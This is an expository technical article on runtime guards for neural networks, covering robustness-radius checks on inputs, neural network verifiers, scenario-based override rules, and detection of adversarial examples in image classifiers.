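# Runtime guards for neural networks: robustness checks on inputs and scenario-based override rules

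## What the two guards do

A runtime guard examines a neural network's input or output while the network is in operation, and can reject or change the network's decision. One kind, the robustness check, tests whether the network gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of an input, and rejects the input if it does not. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, proposed what they believed to be the first validator that judges an input by how much it can be altered before the network's answer changes. The other kind, the override rule, is a hand-written instruction that replaces the network's output in a situation the rule's author has described beforehand. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, proposed writing these rules as small programs called scenarios.

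The network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the length of a queue, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs one score for each possible answer. In a common design, each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. Training sets the weights from examples, and nobody can tell from the weights why a particular score is high. The network is a classifier if the possible answers are labels, such as the ten digits, and a controller if they are actions, such as which job a computer cluster should start next. In both cases, the system chooses the answer with the highest score.

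Before deployment, developers test the network on examples with known answers to find its average error rate. One of the networks that Liu and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits classified 98.62 percent of its test images correctly, making about one error in every seventy-two images, but that average can't show whether the network is wrong about a particular image. The network's confidence scores aren't much help either. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that deep networks are often overconfident when they are wrong, and that they can fail even on inputs of the kind they were trained on. Ordinary test sets also contain no adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that the network misclassifies them.

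According to Liu and colleagues, proving the network sound everywhere would mean covering every input that a person can recognise and the network classifies correctly, together with all small changes to it. The space of inputs is far too large for that, and no formula exists for what a person would recognise. They therefore check one input at a time, which they acknowledge is a compromise.

### Local robustness and the robustness radius

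"Slightly altered" needs a distance. The usual one in this work is the maximum-change distance, written L∞: compare two inputs number by number and take the largest difference. Two images lie within 0.01 of each other if no pixel differs by more than 0.01, though every pixel may differ by that much at once. Call the network f and the input x. The network is locally robust at x for a distance δ if

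f(y) = f(x) for every y with max |yᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ.

The robustness radius of x is the largest δ for which this holds. The definition compares the network's output at x with its outputs at nearby inputs, not with the correct output.

Take a network small enough to check by hand, with two inputs and two possible answers, A and B. The score of A is 2x₁ − x₂ and the score of B is always 0, so the network outputs A whenever 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. At the input (0.6, 0.4) the score is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the output is A. Now let each input move by at most r. The worst an adversary can do is lower x₁ by r, which costs 2r, and raise x₂ by r, which costs another r. The score falls by at most 3r and stays positive as long as 3r is below 0.8, so the radius is 0.8/3, or about 0.267. (For any linear score the recipe is the same: divide the score by the sum of the absolute weights.)

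At exactly 0.8/3 an adversary can reach a tie, so there may be no largest safe distance. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, avoid this problem by defining the radius as the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the distances at which some input changes the answer, so the radius here is still 0.8/3.

A robustness check puts a threshold on the radius. With a threshold of 0.1, it accepts (0.6, 0.4) and rejects (0.3, 0.5), where the network also outputs A but with a score of 0.1 and a radius of only 0.033. The check relies on the assumption that wrong answers tend to lie closer than right ones to the boundary between one answer and another. The definition doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

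### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Real networks are not linear, so dividing by a sum of weights no longer works. Each ReLU neuron is either active and passes its sum on, or inactive and outputs zero. The network is linear for any one pattern of active and inactive neurons, but the number of possible patterns doubles with each added neuron. Verifying such networks is NP-complete, as Elsaleh and colleagues note, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as the network grows.

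A verifier is a program that attempts the proof. Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether local robustness holds, while an incomplete verifier is faster but may return "unknown". The incomplete verifier is faster because it works with ranges. It starts with the range of each input, computes a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value, and ends with a range for the final score. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes complete methods as computing exact bounds on the output, and incomplete but sound methods as computing valid bounds that may be too wide.

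The toy network shows where the extra width comes from. Suppose it computes the same score through two hidden neurons, u = 2x₁ + x₂ and v = 2x₂, and then takes u − v. Both are positive around (0.6, 0.4), so ReLU does not change them. For r = 0.18, u lies between 1.06 and 2.14, and v between 0.44 and 1.16. The smallest difference these ranges allow is 1.06 − 1.16 = −0.10. Because this is negative, the verifier cannot exclude B and returns "unknown", although the true radius is 0.267 and the property holds. No input can produce this difference, because u reaches its minimum only when x₂ is small and v reaches its maximum only when x₂ is large. Computing each neuron's range separately ignores this shared dependence on x₂. With these ranges the verifier can prove robustness only for r below 0.8/5 = 0.16.

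This is why an incomplete verifier yields a lower bound on the radius. It reports that local robustness holds only when it has a proof, but the property may also hold when it returns "unknown". Liu and colleagues compute the radius by binary search. They test the distance midway between the largest one proven so far and the smallest one the verifier could not prove, replace one of the two according to the result, and stop once the gap is small enough. On the toy network, this search would reach 0.267 with a complete verifier and 0.16 with the range method. A guard that relies on the lower figure never overestimates an input's robustness, but it rejects some inputs that are robust enough to pass. With a threshold of 0.2, it would reject (0.6, 0.4) only because the range method's arithmetic is loose.

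Splitting the range of x₂ at 0.4 and treating the two halves separately removes the looseness. For r = 0.18, the difference u − v is then at least 0.26 in the lower half and at least 0.08 in the upper half, which completes the proof. Branch-and-bound verifiers keep splitting until they have settled every piece, though they usually split on whether a neuron is active rather than on the inputs.

That can take a very long time. Elsaleh and colleagues used a complete verifier to try to compute the radius of 1,000 handwritten digits, to a precision of 0.001, on a fully connected network. It finished within the time limit for 160 of them, and for 185 when it could reuse information from earlier queries about the same image. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for six image classifiers trained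 for provable robustness. With 1,000 seconds per question, the winning tool left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered, including 14.33 percent of those on the hardest network. Few systems can wait 1,000 seconds for a guard. Even with a complete verifier, a guard will sometimes reach its deadline without an answer, so its designers must decide what it does in that case (the cautious choice is to reject). However, *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, considers complete verification feasible for simple networks such as those in aircraft control.

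Verifiers are also software and have bugs and rounding errors, so trusting a proof means trusting the program that produced it. At the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as missing its counterexample. The winner had a good record, with one such result against 3,164 instances verified.

### Override rules

An override rule needs none of this machinery. Katz writes it as a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩, where P is a condition on the network's inputs, Q a condition on its outputs, and α an action. Whenever P and Q both hold, the system takes α, whatever the scores were. One of his examples, carried over to the toy network, is

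⟨x₁ > 0 and x₂ < x₁, true, B⟩.

Here Q is "true", so the rule depends only on the inputs. At (0.6, 0.4) the network outputs A, but 0.6 is positive and 0.4 is smaller than 0.6, so P holds and the system takes B. If Q were instead "the score of A is above 1", the rule would not apply, because the score is 0.8, and the system would keep A.

This rule, in its original form, and the robustness check at threshold 0.1 give opposite results on two inputs. At (0.6, 0.4), the check accepts the input and the rule overrides the network's answer. At (0.3, 0.5), the check rejects the input, but the rule lets A through because 0.5 is not smaller than 0.3. Both work as intended. They differ because the check measures how stable the network's answer is, while the rule encodes an engineer's judgment of that answer in that situation. An answer can be stable even if the engineer never wants the network to give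 it.

Katz gives a practical example from DeepRM, a system in which a network assigns computing resources to waiting jobs. The network sometimes tried to give resources to a job that did not exist, so the developers added a rule. If a place in the queue is empty (P) and the network selects it (Q), the system performs "pass" (α) and starts nothing new. This takes little compute and anyone can read it, but somebody had to know about the fault and be able to state the condition before writing the rule. Stating the condition is easy for queue slots but close to impossible for pixels. Liu and colleagues make this point about guards that test outputs against a safety specification, noting that image classification has no such specification. Override rules therefore suit controllers, whose inputs and actions have plain meanings, much better than they suit image classifiers.

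### After a rejection

The triple includes a replacement action, but a robustness check only issues a refusal and leaves the next step to the rest of the system. The system can abstain by returning no answer, or hand the case to a human expert; *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) surveys models designed to do this. It can also switch to a simpler controller. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which conventional software takes over when the system drops an output.

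How good these options are depends on what the machine is doing at the time. A mail sorter can put an envelope aside, but a robot carrying a mug has to do something with it. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that uses this example, resting the mug on a surface is a fallback only if there is a suitable surface and a feasible way to reach it, and a safe stop still leaves the task undone. The survey adds that a shared fault in sensing or timing can invalidate the fallback along with the original command. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks designers to specify, for each condition they monitor, a threshold, a required response, a deadline for that response and an authority who resolves the event. The deadline can be hard to meet with a robustness check because verification takes time, and an alarm is useless if it arrives after the last moment for safe intervention.

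### False alarms and detections

Since a rejection always costs something, one number cannot describe how good a guard is. The detection rate is the share of misclassified or adversarial inputs that the guard rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that it rejects. (For a controller, somebody must first decide what counts as a correct action, which is seldom as clear as the label on a digit.)

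Suppose, with invented figures, that a network receives 1,000 inputs and gets 950 right and 50 wrong. The guard rejects 45 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones, so its detection rate is 90 percent and its false alarm rate is 10 percent. Of the 860 inputs it accepts, 5 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted answers drops from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. However, the network was right on 95 of the 140 rejected inputs. A guard could reach a detection rate of 100 percent by rejecting everything, or avoid all false alarms by rejecting nothing. Raising the threshold of a robustness check never lowers either rate, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) similarly describes a good monitor as one that makes the system safer without making it less available.

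The two rates don't account for how often the network errs. If the guard still catches 90 percent of errors and rejects 10 percent of correct answers, but the network is wrong on only 10 inputs in 1,000, the guard catches 9 errors and raises 99 false alarms, or eleven for every error caught. A person who reviews every rejection will mostly be confirming correct answers, and may soon stop looking closely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload among the ways a monitor can fail.

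## Rejecting inputs by robustness radius: the 2020 image experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the assumption behind the robustness check, that wrong answers come with smaller radii than right ones, on two standard collections of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. For each of their three main networks, they computed the radius of 100 images from each of six categories. One category was valid inputs, which are test images that the network classified correctly, and another was natural errors, which are ordinary test images that it misclassified. The other four contained adversarial examples that had fooled the network, produced by three attacks, one of them run at two strengths.

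### Where each attack stops

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, works out for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would make the network's answer worse. It then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x)),

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. FGSM takes this one step and never looks for the boundary between labels. Liu and colleagues ran it with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. The Carlini–Wagner attack solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest change that produces a wrong label. HopSkipJump needs no access to the network's weights and uses only the labels that the network returns. It begins with an image that already gets a wrong label and moves it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong.

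Where an attack stops has a large effect on the radius. An adversarial example x′ and its original x have different labels, so the radius of x′ cannot exceed the distance between them:

R(x′) ≤ max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.

An FGSM example with ε = 0.05 therefore has a radius of at most 0.05. Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump examples usually have much smaller radii than this, because both attacks finish just across the boundary, where a tiny further change alters the label again. Liu and colleagues call these attacks strong because they alter the image so little, but the guard catches them more easily than FGSM examples and natural errors, which no search has placed next to the boundary. An attacker who knew about the guard could, however, go further past the boundary.

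### What a radius costs

The verifier in these experiments was ERAN, which has a complete and an incomplete mode. Each step of the binary search for a radius used ERAN to check whether the network was locally robust at the input for a given distance. Liu and colleagues started from the range between 0 and 0.256 and stopped once it was narrower than 0.001. For example, if the true radius is 0.0213, the check fails at 0.128, 0.064 and 0.032, passes at 0.016 and fails at 0.024. The search continues this way and returns 0.021 after nine checks.

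In complete mode, each question took an average of 11 seconds on a desktop computer for a network of only 100 neurons, so nine questions for one digit took more than a minute and a half. In incomplete mode, a question about the same network took roughly a quarter of a second, so a full search took about two seconds.

A guard with a fixed threshold can skip the search for the exact robustness radius. If the threshold is 0.010, the guard only has to check once whether the network is robust within that distance of the input.

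The incomplete mode gives a lower bound on the radius. On the 100-neuron network, Liu and colleagues could compare this bound with the exact radius, and nonzero bounds were between 44 and 100 percent of the exact value. This variation is a problem because developers can't correct for it by rescaling the threshold, as they could if the bound were always half the exact radius. For example, two images with the same exact radius of 0.02 might get bounds of 0.009 and 0.02, and a guard with a threshold of 0.010 would reject only the first. An image whose bound is zero fails at every threshold. Even so, valid inputs had clearly larger radii than the other categories by either measure.

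Liu and colleagues have no comparison between ERAN's bounds and exact radii for their convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and are the more usual design for images. After several days, the complete verifier had not produced exact radii for the main MNIST convolutional network. All the bounds on that network were 0.04 or less, and Liu and colleagues say they do not know how close these are to the exact values. The thresholds they report are therefore specific to ERAN's bound on a particular network. A developer who switched to a tighter verifier would get larger bounds and would have to set the threshold again.

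An incomplete question took less than a second on 26 of the 34 networks in the study and up to 2.7 seconds on the slowest. On the three CIFAR-10 networks it took between 1.7 and 2.4 seconds, which is slow for a camera that delivers several images a second. Liu and colleagues did not use a graphics processor, which could have shortened these times. But the networks were also small, and the researchers left out the more accurate CIFAR-10 networks of the time because verifiers could not handle their layer types.

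### Results on handwritten digits

The most detailed results are for the convolutional MNIST network, which had 98.62 percent accuracy and took 0.23 seconds per incomplete query. Liu and colleagues tried eight thresholds on the first 100 images in each category, then on 100 random images from each. The table gives the percentage of images that the guard rejected, with results for the first 100 before the slash and for the random 100 after it.

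| Threshold | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 4 | 8 / 7 | 13 / 16 | 24 / 28 |
| Natural errors | 14 / 14 | 28 / 29 | 49 / 48 | 66 / 69 | 75 / 80 | 89 / 90 | 97 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17 / 13 | 42 / 38 | 62 / 59 | 88 / 79 | 95 / 97 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
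| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 27 / 24 | 57 / 56 | 87 / 79 | 100 / 95 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48 / 47 | 77 / 79 | 89 / 89 | 96 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| HopSkipJump | 91 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Liu and colleagues highlight the results for the 0.010 threshold in their introduction. On the first 100 images, the false alarm rate was 3 percent, and the threshold rejected 75 percent of natural errors and between 95 and 100 percent of each kind of attack. The random images are a useful check on these figures, because a threshold can look better than it is on the images used to choose it. On the random images, the false alarm rate was only one percentage point higher. The second sample is a much weaker check for natural errors. An accuracy of 98.62 percent on the 10,000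 MNIST test images leaves 138 errors, so two samples of 100 errors must share at least 62 images.

The order in which the guard eliminates the categories as the threshold rises fits the explanation of where the attacks stop. A threshold of 0.004 catches every HopSkipJump example, while a threshold of 0.010 still misses a quarter of the first 100 natural errors. The guard's perfect scores are therefore on the inputs that are easiest for it to catch. If nobody is attacking the system, it will encounter only the natural errors, so the relevant detection rate is the 75 percent measured at 0.010.

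Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold based on the false alarm rate the application can tolerate. A threshold chosen for one network does not carry over to another. The average bound for valid inputs ranged from 0.0028 to 0.0249 across their MNIST networks. On the network with the lowest average, a threshold of 0.010 would reject most correct answers.

### What the guard does to 10,000 images

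Of 10,000 clean images, with no attacks among them, the network classifies 9,862 correctly and 138 incorrectly. If the rejection rates from the first 100 hold throughout, a guard with a threshold of 0.010 rejects 3 percent of the right answers, about 296, and 75 percent of the wrong ones, about 104. It accepts roughly 9,600 answers, of which 34 or 35 are wrong. The error rate falls from 1.38 percent to about 0.36 percent, but the guard gives no answer for 4 percent of the images, and only about a quarter of the rejected answers are wrong.

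The same arithmetic for a looser and a stricter guard gives:

| Threshold | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0 | 68 | 99.29% |
| 0.010 | 296 | 104 | 99.64% |
| 0.014 | 1,282 | 134 | 99.95% |

Moving the threshold from 0.006 to 0.010 costs about eight right answers for each additional error caught. Moving it on to 0.014 costs more than thirty. (The zero in the first row is surely too good. A guard that wrongly rejected 1 percent of valid inputs would still have a fair chance of rejecting none in a sample of 200, and in 10,000 images it would raise about 99 false alarms, more than the number of errors it caught.)

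It is less clear that a verifier is needed to get these results. The division that gives the radius for a linear score also works roughly for a real network close to the input, with the slopes of the scores in place of the weights:

R(x) ≈ (lead of the chosen label over its rival) / (sum of the absolute slopes of that lead, pixel by pixel).

A small radius can therefore come from a narrow lead or from steep slopes. Liu and colleagues emphasise the slopes because they believe that adversarial examples often lie where gradients are large. But the lead can be calculated from the network's scores with no extra verification, so a much simpler guard could reject the 4 percent of images with the narrowest leads. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the 138 errors this guard would catch. Verification would add very little on clean images if the simpler guard caught 100 of them, but would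 be worth the quarter of a second it takes if that guard caught only 50. The overconfidence of deep networks is a reason to expect that the slopes help, but the most useful missing result is how much they help.

They compared the verifier's bounds with estimates from CLEVER, a tool that estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example without proving anything. CLEVER's estimates were further from the exact radii than the verifier's bounds and separated valid inputs from the other categories less clearly. In a looser comparison with other detectors, they judged their method "comparable (if not better)". They explained that a fair comparison was hard because the other detectors' code was not open and many results were available only as graphs.

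### What 100 detections out of 100 can establish

A guard that misses a share m of some kind of attack has a probability of (1 − m)¹⁰⁰ of catching 100 in a row. This is 37 percent for a guard that misses 1 percent of attacks and just under 5 percent for one that misses 3 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, then, 100 detections out of 100 rule out a miss rate much above 3 percent, but not one of 1 or 2 percent. This result is good evidence that the guard catches nearly all attacks of this kind, but weak evidence for anyone who has to withstand thousands of attempts.

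The false alarm rate is also uncertain. Three rejections in 100 valid inputs are compatible with a true rate from 0.6 to 8.5 percent. In the example of 10,000 images, that means between about 60 and 840 correct answers would be rejected. The 75 percent detection rate for natural errors has a range of roughly 65 to 83 percent. Larger samples would have narrowed these ranges. This would have been easy for valid inputs, since MNIST supplies thousands of them and each needs only one robustness check at a fixed threshold.

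All of these ranges depend on future inputs resembling the sampled ones. The researchers generated the attacks with a public toolbox at its default settings, except for ε in FGSM. They used only images that a person could assign to one of the classes, so the figures do not cover blank frames, static, or photographs of anything outside those classes.

### The failure on CIFAR-10

The averages that Liu and colleagues report for all 34 networks support their observation for natural errors but not for FGSM on CIFAR-10, although they conclude that it holds on every network. For natural errors, the valid average is at least 1.6 times the error average on each network. The three CIFAR-10 networks have the same arrangement of layers but differ in their activation, the function each neuron applies to its weighted sum. One uses ReLU, and the others use the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh.

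| Activation | Accuracy | Valid inputs | Natural errors | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | Carlini–Wagner | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 73.66% | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Sigmoid | 65.30% | 0.0025 | 0.0014 | 0.0029 | 0.0022 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| Tanh | 70.68% | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

With ε = 0.1, the average for FGSM examples equals the valid average on the ReLU network and exceeds it on the other two. With ε = 0.05, it is slightly lower than the valid average on all three. The general claim can still hold on one reading, because their formal statement compares valid inputs with all wrong answers pooled. If the five wrong categories count equally, the ReLU network's valid average is still nearly double the pooled one. But they also write that the pattern holds for adversarial examples from every attack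 they tried, and the FGSM averages contradict that.

The averages are fragile because each uses only the first ten images in its category. Liu and colleagues thought ten enough for comparing averages, and HopSkipJump examples take a long time to generate. Ten may be enough for MNIST, where the average for valid inputs is often two or three times that for natural errors, but it is too few for CIFAR-10, where the gaps are 0.0001 to 0.0004. If the researchers kept the search settings they describe for the 100-neuron network, the search could return only multiples of 0.0005, and two images moving by one step each would shift an average by 0.0001. These averages therefore show no usable difference between FGSM examples and valid inputs. This agrees with the larger sample of 100 images per category on the ReLU network, in which the researchers found the two almost indistinguishable.

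Liu and colleagues attribute the method's failure on the ReLU network to the network's low accuracy, which they think leaves large "holes" for adversarial examples in the input space. Another possible cause is the length of the FGSM step. On this network, ε = 0.1 is almost 60 times the average bound of a valid input, compared with less than 6 times on the main MNIST network. A step that long could move an image deep into the region of another label, where its radius may be as large as a valid input's.

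The MNIST networks provide some evidence for the first explanation, low accuracy. On the network where valid inputs have an average robustness radius of only 0.0028, which is 97.52 percent accurate, a step of 0.1 is about 36 times as long as that radius, yet FGSM examples still average only 0.0015. Step length alone therefore does not seem to explain the result, though this comparison too rests on ten images per category. An accurate CIFAR-10 network would be a better test, but the verifiers could not handle those networks. If low accuracy is the cause, the guard works worst on the networks that make the most mistakes.

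### Checking the distribution of radii

Liu and colleagues worried about an attacker who knows the network and the guard and makes adversarial examples with large radii. They thought such examples would be hard to find on an accurate network, but they looked for a further obstacle. When they plotted the radii of valid inputs, the result looked like a normal distribution. If valid radii follow this distribution, they reasoned, an attacker must produce examples whose radii are large and also fit the distribution.

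Liu and colleagues tested for a normal distribution with D'Agostino and Pearson's test, which combines measures of a sample's lopsidedness and tail heaviness into one number, K². The p-value is the probability of a K² at least this large if the data are normal, and for reasonably large samples it is close to exp(−K²/2). They took 100 valid inputs for each network and counted a p-value above 0.05 as a pass. By their count, 25 networks passed and 9 did not.

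The published split of 25 passes and 9 failures fits a cut-off of 0.01, while at 0.05 the listed p-values give 22 passes and 12 failures. But the paper describes the 100-neuron network, with a p-value of 0.033, as failing, which is true at 0.05 but not at 0.01. With either cut-off, too many networks fail for the radii to be normally distributed in general. If all 34 sets of radii were normal, about two would be expected to fail at 0.05. A pass doesn't prove normality either, as it means only that 100 radii did not reveal a clear departure from it.

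They could not say why some networks pass, but suggested that medium-sized networks with high accuracy usually do. Accuracy is a poor guide in their own results. The most accurate of the 34 networks, at 99.11 percent, fails with a p-value of 0.001, and the least accurate, the sigmoid network for CIFAR-10, passes with 0.839. A later study, *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, also examines how the radius varies across a network's inputs, under the name "critical ε value". It uses a complete verifier, which removes one source of doubt: with an incomplete verifier, the shape of the curve may owe as much to looseness in the bounds as to the network. (On the 100-neuron network, where Liu and colleagues had exact radii as well, those failed the normality test too.)

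The guard built on this idea keeps a sliding window of recent inputs that it has accepted as valid. When an input with radius r arrives, the guard compares the p-value of the current window, p_old, with the p-value after the new input replaces the oldest one, p_new. It accepts the input if

r ≥ σ₀ or p_old − p_new ≤ σ₁.

An accepted input replaces the oldest one in the window, while a rejected input leaves the window unchanged. For the main MNIST network, Liu and colleagues set the window to 50 inputs, σ₀ to 0.014 and σ₁ to 0.001. They say they have no method for choosing σ₀ and σ₁.

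Because the two conditions are joined by "or", an adversarial example with a radius of 0.014 or more passes whatever it does to the distribution. The distribution test therefore cannot stop an attacker whose examples have large radii, and can only admit inputs that the threshold would have rejected. Replacing "or" with "and" would create the obstacle that Liu and colleagues describe, but the guard would then reject at least as many valid inputs as the plain threshold at 0.014, which already rejects 13 percent of them.

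The second condition also has weaknesses. D'Agostino and Pearson's test measures the shape of a distribution, not its average, so a window of small radii passes as easily as a window of large ones if the small radii form a bell curve. The condition is also always met once p_old is 0.001 or less, because a p-value cannot fall below zero and so no input can lower it by more than 0.001. The guard then accepts every input until p_old rises above 0.001. This can happen without an attacker, since the p-value for 100 valid inputs was already below 0.001 on six of the 34 networks.

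Liu and colleagues tested the guard on a stream of 100 valid inputs, one natural error and 400 adversarial examples, 100 from each category. With the inputs in sequence, it rejected all 401 misclassified inputs and only 3 valid ones. They then shuffled the stream ten times, which is closer to how inputs would arrive in use, and the results got worse. The guard rejected 5 valid inputs on average, but the result for adversarial examples is unclear. Read literally, their sentence means that the guard rejected only 28 of the 400, so it would have missed most of them. However, they go on to attribute some wrongly accepted inputs to the second condition, which suggests that 28 is the number it accepted, a miss rate of 7 percent. This reading seems more likely, but the wording doesn't settle it.

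Even on the milder reading, a fixed threshold does better than the distribution method. In both orders, the first condition alone accepted 87 of the valid inputs and none of the wrong answers. In the shuffled stream, the second condition accepted 8 more valid inputs but also 28 adversarial examples. Judging by the rates for the first 100 images in each category, a fixed threshold of 0.010 would reject 3 valid inputs and miss 5 of the 400 adversarial examples. It would also need only one robustness check per image, while the distribution method has to run the whole binary search to find the radius.

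## What a passed robustness check proves

When a robustness check with threshold e accepts an input, the network gives the same answer to everything within e of that input. Suppose an attacker produced the accepted input x′ by altering an original x by at most e. Distance is the same in both directions, so x is one of the inputs within e of x′, and both get the same answer:

if R(x′) ≥ e and max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e, then f(x′) = f(x).

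This holds even when the guard has no access to x. An incomplete verifier gives the same guarantee as a complete one, because its bound never exceeds the true radius. The guarantee also holds however the attacker chose x′, even if the attacker knows the weights, the verifier and the threshold.

It reaches twice as far if the original would pass the check too. Two inputs with different answers must satisfy

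max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≥ R(x) + R(x′).

Two inputs that get different answers must be at least the sum of their robustness radii apart. Otherwise their neighbourhoods would overlap, and the network would have to give two answers to an input in the overlap. If both radii are at least e, the inputs are at least 2e apart. For example, the toy network that outputs A when 2x₁ − x₂ is positive gives the input (0.6, 0.4) a radius of 0.267. If the check requires a radius of at least 0.1, an attacker has to move this input by at least 0.367 to get the answer B accepted. The input (0.23, 0.77), with a score of −0.31 and a radius of 0.103, is just far enough away.

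A passed robustness check does not prove that the answer is correct. It guarantees that the network gives the same answer at x′ as at x, so if the network misclassifies the original, it misclassifies every accepted alteration within e in the same way. A network that answers "7" to every image has an unlimited radius everywhere and passes every check. In the 2020 digit experiments, a quarter of the first 100 natural errors passed the threshold of 0.010. The verifier's proofs for those images were sound even though the network's answers were wrong. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, mention that the drafters of an aviation standard for machine learning call local robustness "stability", which is probably the better name.

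### A threshold of 0.010 against changes of 0.05 and 0.1

At the threshold of 0.010 that Liu and colleagues highlight, the guarantee covers alterations of up to 0.010, or 0.020 if the original input also passes. Their FGSM attacks moved pixels by 0.05 and 0.1, five and ten times the threshold, so the high rejection rates for those attacks are empirical results for one attack on one network. The mathematics allows an input altered that much to be misclassified and still have a radius above 0.010, as happened with 5 of the first 100 examples at 0.1.

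Raising the threshold until the guarantee covers these attacks would make the guard useless on this network. The threshold would have to be 0.05 to cover every alteration of 0.05 with no condition on the original. The bounds that Liu and colleagues computed for images on this network were all 0.04 or less, so the guard would reject every one of those images. The doubled version of the guarantee needs a threshold of only 0.025, but the guard already rejected about a quarter of valid inputs at 0.016 and would probably reject most of them at 0.025.

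### Networks with a "refuse" answer

A network trained in the ordinary way has small radii because nothing in its training enlarges them. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) build the check into the network as an extra answer, "refuse", and train the network with that answer included. They use ordinary straight-line distance, written L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each number.

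Their check needs a limit on how fast each score can change. A number Kᵢ is a Lipschitz bound for score i if moving the input by a distance d never changes the score by more than Kᵢ · d. Let j be the label with the highest score, yⱼ, and let yᵢ be the score of a rival. Within a distance ε of the input, yⱼ can fall by at most Kⱼε and yᵢ can rise by at most Kᵢε. The rival therefore cannot overtake if

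yⱼ − Kⱼε > yᵢ + Kᵢε, or equivalently yⱼ > yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

This has to hold for every rival, so the score of "refuse" is the largest of the right-hand sides:

y_refuse = max over i ≠ j of [ yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε ].

The system then picks the highest score as usual. If that score is not "refuse", the network is locally robust at this input for the distance ε. In the toy network, the score of A has the Lipschitz bound √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, and the score of B never changes, so its bound is 0. With ε = 0.1, the refuse score is 0.224 wherever A leads. The network returns A at (0.6, 0.4), where the score of A is 0.8, and "refuse" at (0.3, 0.5), where the score of A is 0.1.

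The formula assumes that one alteration can have the worst possible effect on both scores at once, which is often too pessimistic. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that bounds the difference yⱼ − yᵢ directly.

A network is globally robust for a distance ε if any two inputs within that distance get the same answer, unless the network refuses at least one of them. A network that must always answer can meet this condition only if it gives every input the same answer, because otherwise some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two labels. A network that refuses every input that fails a robustness check for distance ε/2 is globally robust for ε, by the same overlap argument as before. The property covers every pair of inputs, including untested pairs, but it guarantees only that nearby inputs don't get different answers, not that the answers are correct.

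A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. ReLU's factor is 1 because it never stretches the difference. Multiplying the factors of all the layers gives a valid Lipschitz bound for the whole network, but the bound is usually far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues obtained a product of more than ten million, which is so large that the network would reject practically every input.

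During training, "refuse" counts as a wrong answer for every image, so the network improves only by giving the right label a lead large enough to certify. Training therefore raises the leads and also lowers the upper bounds on how fast the network's output can change. For the CIFAR-10 network, the bound was 15.8 and the highest rate of change found was 11.0, so the bound was at most 1.44 times too large.

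Leino and colleagues prove that using the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, rather than the steepest slope near the input being checked, does not in principle limit which inputs can be certified. If a network's local slopes are enough to certify some finite set of inputs, another network exists that gives the same answers on those inputs and for which a single global bound certifies all of them. They acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find this other network.

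The global bound makes checks fast because developers compute it once, after training, and each check then takes little more work than comparing a few scores. With a graphics card, Leino and colleagues certified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, while an older method took about 42 minutes. The incomplete verifier in the 2020 experiments needed about two seconds for a single CIFAR-10 image, though on an ordinary processor and for a different distance. Deadlines are therefore no longer a problem for a guard that uses the global bound, provided that the developers are free to train the network this way.

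### Certified accuracy in 2021 and 2026

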